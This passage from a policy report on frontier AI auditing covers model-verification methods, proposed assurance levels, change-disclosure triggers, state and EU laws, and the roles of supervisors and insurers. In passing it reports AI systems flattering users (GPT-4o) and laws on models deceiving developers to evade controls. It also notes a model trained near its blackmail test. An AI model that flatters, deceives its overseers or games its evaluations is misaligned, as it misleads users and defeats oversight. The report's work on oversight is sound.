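| Secure enclave | The chip and its maker | Tested on small models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics, and the choice of files | Research, too slow for the largest models |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant trial of enclaves. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used enclaves with PySyft software so that the evaluator could not see the model and the developer could not see the tests. The trial used only small models that were not in commercial use. Researchers are also working on "proof of training", which would show how a developer used its computing power and so help to expose unreported training.

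These methods would reveal a swapped model. They would also reveal an edited instruction if the code covered the system prompt and classifiers. But they prove only that a model is the same one, not that it behaves well. With GPT-4o, a perfect proof would have confirmed that users were getting the flattering model OpenAI had tested.

### How much an audit can promise

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should state how much confidence their audits justify, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates reflect what they thought was possible in January 2026.

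| Level | Length and access | Cost | Feasible | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to months; outputs, reasoning, token probabilities | $300,000–600,000 | Now | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months; some internal signals, logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; all models, training data and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 | Very sophisticated deception; weaknesses common to the industry |
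| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 | Entirely new ways to cheat |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and the second for the leading companies. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which is as long as a second-level audit, and had some of the same access, but it was studying the speed of research rather than misconduct.

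The proposed audits would cover a model's unintended behaviour and social effects such as addiction, so they could include flattery. Their conclusions would lapse when the model changed, so a developer could not advertise an audit of last year's version. At the second level and above, auditors would also check that the model they examined is the one in use.

Even at the third level, with everything open to inspection, an auditor could overlook an unknown weakness in the alignment methods that all developers use. This is the most important gap for shared failures. Auditing one company more deeply may not close it, because the auditor has no unaffected model for comparison. An auditor that worked with several developers could run the same tests on their models and look for failures they have in common, but it would need permission to use one client's results when examining another.

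Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all examine models for developers, or for a company that insures AI. Their employers would benefit from a larger market for audits. However, under the proposal an oversight body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, as the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies can, and from the third level upwards someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

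In addition to scheduled audits, there should be incident investigations that, unlike METR's inquiry at OpenAI, don't depend on the company's invitation. Aviation has permanent accident investigators with legal powers to secure evidence. An equivalent body for AI could have asked OpenAI to retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-up signal to test the company's early explanation. A law would have to give the body that power, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire experts.

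### When a developer should have to disclose a change

Rules often require a new report after a "material" or "substantial" change without saying what counts as one. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A new dangerous ability, or a large shift in what the model refuses | Evaluate the model again |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
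| Component | A new system prompt, classifier, routing rule or reasoning limit | Log the change within a set time |

The component trigger would have applied to the edits to Grok's prompt and the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code. Only the drift trigger could have applied to the GPT-4o update, and only if the fixed prompts included some that invite flattery.

Abraham and Bucknall accept that developers could learn to keep a model's answers to the fixed prompts steady while its other behavior drifts. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some secret, would make this harder. Developers would also face higher costs and lose some freedom to make quick repairs. The component trigger requires the least of developers, since they presumably know when they have edited a prompt, but a log of every small edit could make the important ones hard to find.

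Outsiders also need permission to check what developers disclose. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, which is legal protection for people who test models in good faith. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the developer and have no commercial purpose. That last condition could exclude a bank that compares two models before choosing a backup, although that test may matter most to the bank's customers.

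Brundage and colleagues propose protecting testers who follow responsible disclosure practices from both lawsuits and account suspensions. Developers could promise this in their terms of service without waiting for a law, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws.

### What the laws cover

The EU AI Act has the widest reach of the main laws on advanced models. Under Article 55, developers of models in its systemic-risk class must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, requires developers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. These could plausibly include a flattering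 model that encouraged many people to stop taking their medicine, but almost certainly not a chatbot that gives in to customers who demand refunds.

The European rules are weaker on updates. The Commission's guidelines include a computing-power threshold for substantial modifications, but Abraham and Bucknall say it applies mainly to further training. Editing a system prompt, as xAI did with Grok, takes almost no computing power.

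American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

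New York's law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), is nearly identical in scope. Its definitions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

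The single-incident rule is hard to apply to shared failures. Suppose a model cheats customers out of small sums in thousands of shops, and the losses total more than $1 billion. A court might treat this as one incident because one update caused it, or as thousands because each shop had its own victims.

Both laws require a public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. This is their closest provision to a general duty to disclose updates. But the developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its own framework. The report has to cover matters such as languages, intended uses and catastrophic risks, but it doesn't have to mention that the model has become more agreeable.

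Laws in California and New York explicitly cover one kind of alignment failure even if nobody is hurt. A developer must report, within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York, if a model deceives it to get around its controls and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply to deception in a test designed to provoke it. Neither law gives comparable protection to a deceived customer, who would have to rely on ordinary consumer or contract law, usually against the shop that used the model.

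Deployers will learn little from these reports. Both states exempt them from public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A bank could not tell from a summary whether its own model was involved.

Illinois goes further on audits. A law signed in July 2026 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls, and the developer publishes a redacted report. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the law is about catastrophic risk, a developer could pass the audit even if its model had flattered millions of people that year.

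| Law | Ordinary flattery or poor advice | Catastrophic risk | Mandatory outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Only if it amounts to a systemic risk | Yes | No annual audit; outside evaluation in some cases |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |

More audit laws may follow. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would have the federal government license auditors for large developers, and a Virginia law that orders officials to study a similar scheme.

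### Supervisors and insurers

Financial supervisors already have a reason to examine AI use across companies rather than one model at a time. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in 2024 that dependence on a few AI suppliers could make financial firms vulnerable at the same time. A year later it suggested ways for national authorities to monitor this risk. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a shared weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

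Few regulators yet collect the data they would need to trace which banks rely on the same model. A useful register would record which model version and host each important process depends on, since the supplier's name alone does not show which banks an update would reach. Britain can also place critical suppliers to the financial sector under direct oversight, but that regime is mainly meant to keep services running, so it is better suited to outages than to a model that gives bad advice while running normally.

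Supervisors could test for bad advice themselves. Each quarter, a supervisor could send the same 50 invented complaints to every bank's assistant and check whether several assistants had become more generous at the same time. No single bank can make that comparison. The test would be cheap, but supervisors would have to keep changing the complaints so that banks could not prepare for them.

If all of an insurer's customers can fail together, the insurer must be able to pay all of them in the same month, even if such months are rare. Selling more policies to users of the same model increases the most it could owe in one month.

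Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have moved to exclude harm from AI, while others sell special policies for it. An exclusion does nothing to prevent a failure and leaves the deployer to bear the loss. A clear exclusion can still be useful, because a business that knows it has no cover has a reason to demand an audited model or keep a backup. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions. They expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. A shared alignment failure combines features of both kinds of risk, since each claim might be routine but the number of claims is almost impossible to predict.

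### Could audits make developers more alike?

Mandatory audits could make models more alike and so increase the risk of shared failures. If every developer has to pass the same tests, they may all adopt the same training methods, and a fault the tests miss could then appear in every model.

California and New York already gently encourage developers to follow shared standards, by requiring them to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry consensus into their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies tend to optimise for whatever measure an auditor uses rather than for the result it is meant to represent. This happened on a small scale when Anthropic trained a model on prompts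 close to its blackmail test.

There is no direct evidence that audits have made AI models more alike, and similarity does less harm if the shared method is good. If audits led every developer to test for flattery before a launch, the models might become more similar but also flatter fewer people. The danger from similarity is greatest when an auditor prescribes a method or publishes a fixed test, and when a few auditors use the same tools to examine every developer.

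Illinois avoids some of this by checking each developer against that developer's own framework. This allows different methods, but it also lets a developer with a weak framework pass. A better compromise might be to require the same result from every developer, such as a low rate of flattery under pressure, and let each choose how to achieve it. Auditors could then use different private tests and replace them often. This would make companies' scores harder to compare, but it would give a better chance that one auditor catches what another has missed.
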